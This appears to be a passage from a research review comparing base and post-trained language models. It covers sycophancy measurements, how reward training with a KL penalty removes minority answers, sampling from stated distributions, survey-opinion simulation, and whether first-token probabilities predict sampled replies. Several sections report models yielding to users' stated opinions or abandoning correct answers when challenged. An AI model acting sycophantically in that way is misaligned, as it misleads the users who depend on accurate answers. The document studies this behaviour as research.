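Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the three sets of sycophancy items on newer open models. Their base models scored almost the same, although they came from different developers:

| Model family | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 93.5% |

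These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a base model evidently doesn't have to be very large to agree with users on these items. But they are also far newer than davinci and were trained on different text, so we can't learn much about the effect of size by comparing them with the 2023 results.

Yang and colleagues let the models write replies, had another model judge whether each one matched the user's opinion, and dropped those with no clear stance. Their score is the share of the remaining sampled replies that agreed with the user, rather than an average of letter probabilities or a majority count. If 36 of 100 replies agreed, 14 disagreed and 50 were unclear, the score would be 72%, though only 36% of all replies agreed.

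Whether 50% is neutral also depends on the number of options. Yang and colleagues treat it as neutral because their prompts offer two choices. But in the philosophy sample used in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, 74 of 300 matching answers were C or a later letter. Those items had at least three options, so a model with no preference would match the user less than half the time.

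### Why later studies disagreed about base models

Other 2026 studies used questions with correct answers and found both very high and very low rates of sycophancy in base models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They counted a switch only when a model answered an item correctly without the cue but chose the cued wrong answer with it. The Llama 3.1 8B base model switched on 11 items, and its instruction-tuned version switched on about 5,950. Three other base models produced 1.2% to 3.9% as many switches as their tuned versions, but base Qwen 2.5 7B produced about one and a half times as many as its tuned version.

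These counts depend on whether a base model can answer the question in the first place, which may be why they seem to show that post-training creates the behaviour. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a later paper from an overlapping team, four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers gave both the base and tuned versions plain text, the base models switched often. On items that both versions could answer, tuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six models. In OLMo 2, switching rose from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of letter probabilities.

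Qwen may be an exception because of its training data. Its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and generate part of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but could not test it with their comparison.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the timing, from 741 checkpoints of 30 models. In its test, the researchers write the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, and the user then gives an opinion or challenges the verdict. Because models sometimes change a verdict without any pressure, the test includes a control in which the user makes a neutral remark. At the end of the first stage of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, the average probability of changing the verdict after the neutral remark was 46%. Without the control, much of this instability could be mistaken for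 sycophancy.

An opposing opinion raised OLMo 3 7B's probability of changing the verdict by 24 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. This effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added text containing instructions, before the model became what they call a base model. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded to users from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B mostly did not, although its pretraining text also included instruction-style sources, and the effect rose from 10 to 27 points only with supervised fine-tuning. Instruction data may be important, but its presence alone does not determine how a base model will behave.

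Huang and Cai also found that a model's average can stay the same while the questions that cause it to yield change. In most of the pretraining sequences they studied, neighbouring checkpoints shared little of the pattern of which questions caused yielding, after accounting for verdicts that changed without pressure. The average-probability and majority-count scores both discard this pattern, so a stable score across checkpoints does not mean that the same items remain risky.

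### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues address a problem that affects every count of changed answers. A user's claim changes the likelier answer only if its effect exceeds the lead that the original answer already had. They measure both in log-odds. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's original answer and $x$ the answer the user suggests, then

$$\text{gap} = \ln p(\hat{a}) - \ln p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap without the claim} - \text{gap with the claim}$$

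On the money question, a 70/30 split puts A ahead of B by 0.85 in log-odds. If a user says "I think the answer is B" and this shifts the log-odds by 1 towards B, B rises from 30% to 54% and becomes the likelier answer. In a post-trained model that gives A 97%, A's lead is 3.48, so the same shift raises B only from 3% to about 8%. The majority count for B goes from 0 to 100% in the first model and stays at 0 in the second, while the average-probability score rises by 24 points in the first and 5 in the second. Neither score shows that the user's claim had the same effect on the log-odds in both models.

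Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five training lineages. They found that every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from someone who was usually wrong. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by between two and twenty, which made the answer harder to change even when the claim's push did not shrink.

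Merely mentioning an option's letter caused much of that movement. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, but it produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's claim did. A test that compares a prompt containing a suggestion with one containing no added sentence will count this effect as sycophancy. Comparing the suggestion with a bare mention of the letter removes the effect.

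Base models behaved differently when the user objected to their answer. Yao and colleagues tested the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. The three base models they could test mostly gave up a correct answer on no more than 20% of questions in each fifth. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model in every fifth. An earlier study by Hong and colleagues (2025) also found that models yielded more in conversation after post-training.

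Perez and colleagues tested agreement with an opinion already in the prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that these older results and the results on conversation concern separate behaviours. This distinction helps reconcile studies that attributed their results to different stages of training, but it does not explain why davinci scored so much lower than Anthropic's base models, since both scores came from the same kind of single-turn item.

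## Does later training remove minority answers?

Later training usually makes minority answers rarer, and in several tested models, sampling almost never produces them. But supervised training on answers that split 70/30 would keep the split, and so would reward training if both answers earned the same reward. The probability of B on the money question after later training depends mostly on which answers that training favours and how strongly it keeps the model close to its starting point.

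### Comparing a model with its own base version

Suppose an assistant answers B on the money question in 3% of sampled replies. Perhaps few writers in its training text chose B, or perhaps the model learned a 30% share in pretraining and later training reduced it. Testing only the assistant cannot distinguish these cases, but testing its base model, the same model before later training, can. If the base model answers B 30% of the time, later training must have reduced the share. If it also answers B 3% of the time, the low share comes from the text or from how well the model fitted that text in pretraining.

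The comparison is imperfect because researchers often prompt the two versions differently, and a recent base model may already have learned some assistant-like behaviour from its training text.

### Should an assistant keep the 30%?

A developer may want later training to remove the minority answer, B. In Wagner and Abend's terms, the goal of pretraining is distribution estimation, while the goal of instruction and preference training is response prediction. An assistant that always answers A may therefore be the intended result of its later training.

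Wagner and Abend separate three distributions that people might want from a language model. A completion distribution gives how often text continues in each way. A response distribution reflects which answer the model should return, and normally puts all the probability on the best one. An event distribution gives the probabilities of things in the world, such as a coin landing heads. Mixing them up can have odd results. For example, if a tenth of the public believes that the Earth is flat, a model whose responses matched public opinion would give that answer to one user in ten, possibly with complete confidence.

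The wording of a prompt can change which distribution is appropriate, even for a base model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a well-fitted base model gives "are" a probability equal to its frequency in text at that point. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the ideal probability of "are" is close to 1, because nearly all writers would give that answer, just as they would guess heads for a coin biased towards heads. Phrasing a test item as a quiz can therefore lower the probability of a minority answer before any later training.

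This argument applies less well to the money question, which asks for a preference and so has no correct answer. Writers who answer it report their own preferences, so a well-fitted base model should still split 70/30.

### The optimum under a reward and a KL penalty

Reward alone favours always giving the highest-scoring reply, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would hold even if training explored every possible reply perfectly. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model works against it. Let $p_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for reply $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\pi$ the model in training. The objective is

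$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the β in Wu and colleagues' pretraining rule.) To find the maximum, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels $p_0$ and leaves

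$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The KL divergence is lowest only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the same result. The optimal model assigns each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β.

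For two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If A earns 2β more than B on the money question, its odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, and a 70/30 split becomes about 94.5/5.5. Other reward gaps give these results:

| Reward advantage of A over B | Probability of B at the optimum |
|---|---|
| −2β (B earns more) | 76% |
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5β | 21% |
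| β | 14% |
| 2β | 5.5% |
| 5β | 0.3% |

Reward training can evidently raise a minority answer as well as lower it. With equal rewards, it leaves the split alone.

Even a small gap in rewards can make B almost disappear, because only the ratio of the gap to β matters. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that the log-odds of people preferring one reply to another equal the difference in reward. If 70% of annotators prefer A, matching the split among the writers, A's reward is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 1 the optimum is 84% A and 16% B, and at β = 0.1 B appears about once in 11,000 replies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes the same general point, that weakening the penalty amplifies even small reward gaps, such as those from a slight majority among annotators.

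*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from this formula that every answer the starting model allows keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse (concentration on one or a few outputs). The theorem would hold even if B appeared in only one reply in 11,000, so it does not guarantee that B will appear often.

Raising the temperature cannot generally reverse the change. Training on rewards adds to the log-odds between two answers only when their rewards differ, while temperature divides the log-odds on every question. If training moved a split from 70/30 to 94.5/5.5, a temperature of about 3.4 would restore it. On another question, where both answers earned the same reward and the split stayed at 99/1, that temperature would raise the rare answer from 1% to about 20%.

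Training can also end up with less variety than the formula allows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid replies and 0 for invalid ones. At the ideal optimum, valid replies keep their relative shares, so A and B would stay at 70/30 if both were valid. But a real network may be unable to avoid every invalid reply while keeping all its variety.

One version of a model might keep the starting distribution, in which 2% of replies are invalid, while another always gives a single valid reply that the starting model gave 10% of the time. The second version incurs a KL penalty of 2.3β but earns 0.02 more reward, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.009. The paper predicts this kind of collapse qualitatively. This prediction fits the argument in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the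 pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward and that the KL penalty only opposes it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, even models pretrained for high entropy lost it early in reinforcement learning.

### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues deliberately removed minority answers from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, such as one that favours personal autonomy and one that favours the group, and trained the models to favour one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. The same happened with questions about work and family, two topics excluded from training. Later training can therefore make a minority answer less likely even on topics it never covered, as long as the same value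 is at stake.

These results are majority counts, so they don't show how much probability the other side retained. In a further test, Dierking and colleagues instructed the models to answer from the opposing side. The models did this well at first but got worse as training continued. In most failures, they also couldn't identify which action matched the requested view. Training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default. The models had probably kept some trace of the opposing view, though the extra training may have retaught part of it.

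Supervised training can also restore variety if its examples are varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports on four models trained on people's answers to three opinion surveys. It measures the chance that two answers to the same question match, which is 58% when answers split 70/30 and 90% when they split 94.5/5.5. Before this training, three of the four models gave answers that matched more often than people's did. Training moved their match rates towards the human rate, although the smallest training sets had little effect.

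### Sampling from a stated split

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee gave models a distribution in the prompt and asked for one draw from it. When they told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls at a temperature of 1. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so it was using the instruction to choose an answer. The logit gap between the options was 14.75. With that gap, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The gap was only 6.5 without the instruction, so asking for a 70/30 split raised the probability of A.

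To see whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Their five target distributions were a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even split over five options and two uneven splits over five options. The table shows total variation distances from the target:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, average of five targets | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
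| Instruction-tuned, average of five targets | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Base, 70/30 target | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Instruction-tuned, 70/30 target | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In every family, the instruction-tuned versions did worse on average than the base models. On the 70/30 target, instruction-tuned Llama came very close and did better than its base model, but instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen were as far off as a model that always answers A. All three base models missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30, so they weren't reliable either. Even a perfect sampler would have an average distance of about 0.04 here, because 200 draws seldom match a target exactly.

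Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the decline, as Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning only. In OLMo 2 7B, the average distance grew at every stage:

| OLMo 2 stage | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

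Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures show when the errors grew but not what each method alone would do to a base model.

Additional training of any kind might have had the same effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder. Its developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model further on trillions of tokens that were not instruction data. Qwen2.5-Coder's average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

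The prompts are another possible explanation, since those for the base models included three worked examples and those for the instruction-tuned models included none. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the base-style prompt and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a multiple of the difference to the base model. For Qwen, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. For OLMo 2's supervised stage, the distances were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. The prompt seems to account for less than a quarter of Qwen's original gap.

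"Collapse" describes Qwen better than OLMo 2's supervised stage. Averaged over the five targets, a perfect sampler would give its most likely answer a probability of 0.46. Tuning raised the most likely answer's average probability from 0.59 to 0.85 in Qwen, a strong concentration on one answer. In OLMo 2 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, which is about right on average. OLMo 2's larger error must therefore come from something else, such as favouring the wrong options or being too certain on some targets and too uncertain on others.

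Following a stated distribution is a different ability from reproducing learned frequencies. A base model might give B a 30% probability on the money question because 30% of writers chose it, yet be unable to produce a 70/30 split on request. An assistant might produce the split on request but fail to reproduce the learned frequency. A more direct test would repeat Izzo's corpus counts on the base and post-trained versions of a model with public training data.

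### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Survey questions come closer to the money question, because the prompt does not supply the percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues put their 59 Pew questions on economic matters to three pairs of base and post-trained models. They did so for the American public as a whole and for six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. In one task, which they call emulation, they sampled 100 free-text replies per question and counted the opinions. In the other, estimation, they asked the model to state the percentages. The table gives average total variation distances from people's answers, where an equal guess for all four options scores 0.271:

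| Model | Sampled: base | Sampled: post-trained | Stated: base | Stated: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Samples from each base model came closer to people's answers than samples from its post-trained version for every group. The post-trained models were better at stating the percentages, except in the 7B pair, where the difference was small.

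The base models' sampling was still poor in absolute terms. It was more accurate than the equal guess in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and group, while the post-trained models were less accurate than the equal guess in all 21. The base models were more accurate in all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people, and less accurate in all six for Republicans and very conservative people. Their errors were only slightly larger for the conservative groups, but those groups' answers happened to be much closer to an even split, which made the equal guess harder to beat.

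Total variation distance counts every misplaced answer equally, even if it is only one step away on the scale. On Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, the base models did better than the equal guess in 20 of 21 combinations. They often put probability near the right options without getting the shares right.

A low temperature cannot explain the post-trained models' results, because Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled them at 1.5. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since base models continued an interview transcript while post-trained models were instructed to simulate a participant. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. An answer that is unusual within a group may therefore be especially likely to disappear when an assistant simulates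 a typical member of that group.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) made a similar comparison with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts described individual respondents to the World Values Survey from 12 countries, and Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's. The base model's answers varied more than the people's, with a ratio of 1.22. In the Tülu 3 versions built on it, the ratio was 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after preference optimization and 0.60 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, whereas OLMo 2's errors in Jang and colleagues' test grew about as much during preference optimization as during supervised fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes that other studies also disagree about which stage is responsible, and that they too used different measures.

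Ziaei used greedy decoding, so the model's answers could vary only because the descriptions did. A model that gave A a 70% probability and B a 30% probability for every respondent would always answer A and show no spread. Greedy decoding may also explain why Ziaei found that supervised training on survey answers slightly narrowed the spread of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which uses the models' probabilities instead, found that the spread moved towards the human level.

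In terms of accuracy, developers had no reason to keep the variety of answers in Ziaei's test. Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than the base model or any of the three Tülu versions.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

An assistant that never answers B may still be able to report that 30% of people do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto's *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* measured how closely five post-trained models matched the spread of people's answers, both in the answers they gave and in the percentages they stated. It used survey questions and people's interest in reading particular books. GPT-4's stated percentages had an average distance of 0.229 from people's answers. Its token probabilities had a distance of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every answer equal probability.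 When GPT-4 instead wrote out 30 simulated answers in one reply, the distance was 0.278.

Rescaling GPT-4's token probabilities with a temperature cut their distance to the human answer distribution from 0.550 to 0.273. The original probabilities were far too concentrated on the top answers, but they still contained much of the information about minority answers. The same correction reduced the distance for Llama 3 70B Instruct only from 0.495 to 0.469. Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show how much of the concentration came from post-training.

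Wagner and Abend object that this benchmark assumes a model's answers should vary as people's do. If a prompt asks for an answer from a group of Democrats, a model can reasonably give the group's most common answer every time. The objection is weaker against Jang and colleagues, whose prompts state the desired split. But even there, training rewards each reply separately, and neither A nor B is wrong on its own.

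Asking for a list of answers in one reply also differs from sampling repeatedly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 answers at once, its lists came within 0.05 of the 70/30 target. But the lists had nearly the same order every time, which suggests that the model was arranging answers to match the target rather than drawing each one independently. When asked for a list of one, it again gave the same answer on every call. The Llama 3.1 8B base model could also write fairly accurate lists, so this ability doesn't depend on post-training.

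Opinion questions are a better test of what a model knows than tasks where it can copy percentages from the prompt. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's stated percentages had a distance of 0.22 from people's answers, compared with 0.46 for the replies it gave as 100 described respondents. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options between calls, the distance for those replies fell to 0.36. Slightly different prompts could therefore still produce at least some minority answers.

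Stated percentages are also biased. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three instruction-tuned models of 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer as typical respondents from the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. For 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability. The two methods identified people's most common answer about equally well.

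The stated percentages fitted people's answers better overall because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. On a scale from 0 (one certain answer) to 1 (all options equal), people's answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. Percentages that lean towards an even split will fit any population whose opinions are evenly spread. With no country in the prompt, OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages fitted Mongolia, where answers were close to even, second best of all 66 countries. Such a good fit is weak evidence that a model has learned how common a minority answer is. On the money question, a model might give 60/40 and still answer A in nearly every reply, in which case the percentages would overstate B and the replies would understate it.

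### Larger and commercial models

Apart from Ziaei's study, these comparisons of base and post-trained versions used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the opinion data came from a few surveys. The questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, and opinions may have changed by the models' training cutoffs.

Some commercial assistants also struggle to match a stated 70/30 split. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed it by 0.30, as a model that always answers A would, and Gemini 3 Flash missed it by 0.295. GPT-5.4 missed it by 0.13. Because these models have no public base versions, outside researchers cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 kept more of the variety it had after pretraining or later learned to follow such requests.

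## Do token probabilities predict what a sampled model does?

In the simplest case, token probabilities must predict what a sampled model does. In this case, software draws one token from the model's next-token distribution, at a temperature of 1 and with every token available, after the exact prompt used to compute the probabilities. If the model gives "B" a probability of 30% on the money question, 30% of draws will be "B" in the long run, because the software uses that probability to make the draw.

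Ordinary use differs from this case in several ways. The software may change the distribution before sampling from it, the reply may not begin with the answer, the model may reason before answering, and the probabilities may vary between calls.

### Temperature and truncation

With two possible answers, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T(A)}{p_T(B)} = \left(\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\right)^{1/T}$$

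At a temperature of 0.7, the 70/30 split becomes about 77/23. Rarer answers lose a larger proportion of their probability:

| Minority answer at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.00000001% |

This calculation is exact, so anyone who knows the temperature and the original probabilities can correct for it without drawing a sample.

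Lowering the temperature never removes an answer completely, but truncation can. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes the common truncation methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

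With a threshold of 0.9, top-p leaves the money question at 70/30, because A alone does not reach the threshold. If the split were 91/9, A would be enough and the model would never answer B. At exactly 90/10, B is kept only if the software requires the total to exceed 0.9 rather than just reach it. Many programs apply the temperature before top-p. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the 10% answer to 4.2%, and top-p then removes it. A test that reads the original probabilities would still give this answer 10%, although no sampled reply could contain it.

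### Sharpening tokens is not sharpening replies

The odds formula works for a single token. For longer replies, a low temperature generally does not simply favour the replies that were already most probable.

Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and then adds one of ten equally likely reasons, while its B replies always have the same wording. Each A reply has a probability of 7%, and the single B reply has 30%. Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5 lowers B's share from 30% to 15.5% and leaves the ten reasons equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling them instead raises B's share to 65%, because the ten A replies contribute 10 × 0.07² = 0.049 and the B reply contributes 0.30² = 0.09.

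The results differ because temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token, ignoring how many ways the reply could continue, while sharpening whole replies penalises an answer that has many wordings. According to Zenn and Geiping, in general no single temperature reproduces the sharpened distribution over whole replies unless the rescaling factor is the same after every possible beginning. In the example, that factor is 0.1 after "A" and 1 after "B".

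"The model's most likely answer" can mean two things here. Greedy decoding takes the more likely first token and answers A. Beam search, which keeps several partial replies and looks for the most probable complete one, would return B with as few as two beams. Tests that compare prewritten replies have the same problem. A researcher who scores one of the ten A replies against the B reply would find B more than four times as probable, although the model answers A in 70% of samples.

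### When the reply does not begin with the answer

Many behaviour tests use only the rescaled probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply. Suppose a post-trained model begins with "A" in 20% of replies, with "B" in 10%, and with something else, such as "I would", in the other 70%. The rescaled probabilities favour A by two to one. But if 80% of the replies in the last group go on to choose B and the rest choose A, sampled replies choose B in 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 66% of cases.

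The risk would have been visible in the unscaled probabilities. If a reply that begins with an answer letter always sticks with that answer, the share of replies choosing B must lie between the probability that the first token is "B" and that probability plus the total probability of first tokens that aren't answer letters. In the example, this range is 10% to 80%, which is too wide to be useful. If the answer letters had 97% of the probability, the range would be only three percentage points wide.

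Even when a reply opens with an option letter, that letter may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", in which "A" is an article.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable option letter at the first token differs from the option that the model chooses in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families on 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They identified the written choice with a fine-tuned classifier, which was 99% accurate on a test set of opinion replies.

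On the opinion questions, the answer predicted by token probabilities differed from the sampled answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the rate fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused about half of these questions. On MMLU, disagreement ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model, even though the models were told to reply with only a single letter.

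The written replies came from greedy decoding, so these figures don't compare probabilities with sampled frequencies. If an option letter had been the most likely token overall, the reply would have begun with it, so most mismatches must come from replies that began with something else. Like a majority-count score, the comparison also ignores how much more likely one option is than the other.

In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked whether written answers are also more stable. They tested four models on MMLU:

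| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma's first-token answers were correct only slightly more often than random guesses among four options, but its written answers were correct half the time. Typos, swapped words and reordered options changed written answers less than first-token answers in every model except Mistral, where the two were about equally stable.

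Some of the gap came from reading probabilities at the first token instead of at the answer letter. The Llama 2 models always began with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the second or third token. Reading probabilities at that token made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

### The first-token problem in newer models

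Later work has found the same weakness in newer models. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They used descriptions of real respondents to generate 32 million responses to four surveys of political attitudes.

First-token probabilities predicted people's answers worse than forcing the model to write one valid option in a fixed format. The difference was significant on three of the four surveys. First-token answers also depended heavily on how the options were presented. The researchers listed the options with and without letters, in the original and the reverse order, and measured agreement between the answers on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities,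 0.74 for the forced choice and 0.76 for free-text replies that the model then classified.

This is indirect evidence about sampling, because a method could predict people's answers well without matching the model's own replies. But when reordering the options changes a model's first-token answer, probabilities from one ordering cannot reliably predict its replies under another. *QSTN* (2025) also advises against token-probability methods, but its comparison uses the same four surveys, so it adds little independent support.

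*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On one such prompt, Qwen3 4B gave the letter "A" nearly all the probability and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Its full reply was "A" followed by "50", because it answered the quoted question first. Rescaling the five numbers' probabilities to sum to one still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

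The permitted numbers held less than half the probability on the typical item for all nine models tested. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised that share above half in all nine. It also made the forecasts more informative, raising the average AUC for three Qwen3 models from 0.493 to 0.615. AUC measures how well forecasts separate correct readers from incorrect ones, and 0.5 is chance. The forecasts were still poor, with a slightly higher squared error than always forecasting 50%.

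Prefilling supplies the opening words of a reply, and the probabilities measured after those words predict only samples that begin with them. In the earlier example, a model that gives B a 50% probability after "The answer is (" could choose B in 66% of unconstrained replies.

A score can still be useful when the permitted answers have a low total probability. In another test, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability at the scored position, but the ratio between them separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an average AUC of 0.860. Such a ratio can rank items without estimating how often the model would write "True".

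The first token of a response may also have little effect on whether the answer is right. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, and its twentieth most likely about three in ten million. Forcing the model to start with less likely tokens had comparatively little effect on its accuracy. In the base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the twentieth. Instruction tuning apparently concentrated probability on one opening token, but that probability does not measure the model's confidence in its answer.

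### Adding up the reasoning paths

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then a sum over every chain $z$ the model could write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the probability a model assigns to an answer when it reasons first differs from the probability it assigns when it does not.

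Suppose 60% of a model's chains on the money question focus on the 50% return, and the model answers B after only 2% of them. The other 40% focus on needing cash now, and the model answers B after 95% of those. Overall, it answers B in 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 95%, or about 39%, of replies. The probability of B after a single chain would be either 2% or 95%, so it can't be used to infer the overall rate.

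*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) extends the sum to unfinished chains by adding up every possible continuation of the part already written. In the example, B starts at 39% and moves to 2% or 95% once the chain settles on a theme. A high final probability may therefore reflect only the text already in the chain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows a related effect in models that read images and text. On 200 mathematics problems, researchers asked the models to reason and answer again with their earlier reasoning and answers still in view. After one round, the models were almost certain of their answers but no more accurate.

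The sum has too many terms to compute. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is inadequate for studying a reasoning model. They instead cut chains at chosen points and sample the rest of each one repeatedly.

There are two simple ways to estimate the whole sum from sampled chains. The first is to count the share that end in B, and the second is to average the probability of B over the chains. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the second method for a related purpose. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling the final answer, but most of the randomness comes from sampling the chains. With 200 chains in the example, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for counting and 3.2 for averaging. Averaging, which uses log probabilities, would need about 174 chains to match the precision of counting with 200.

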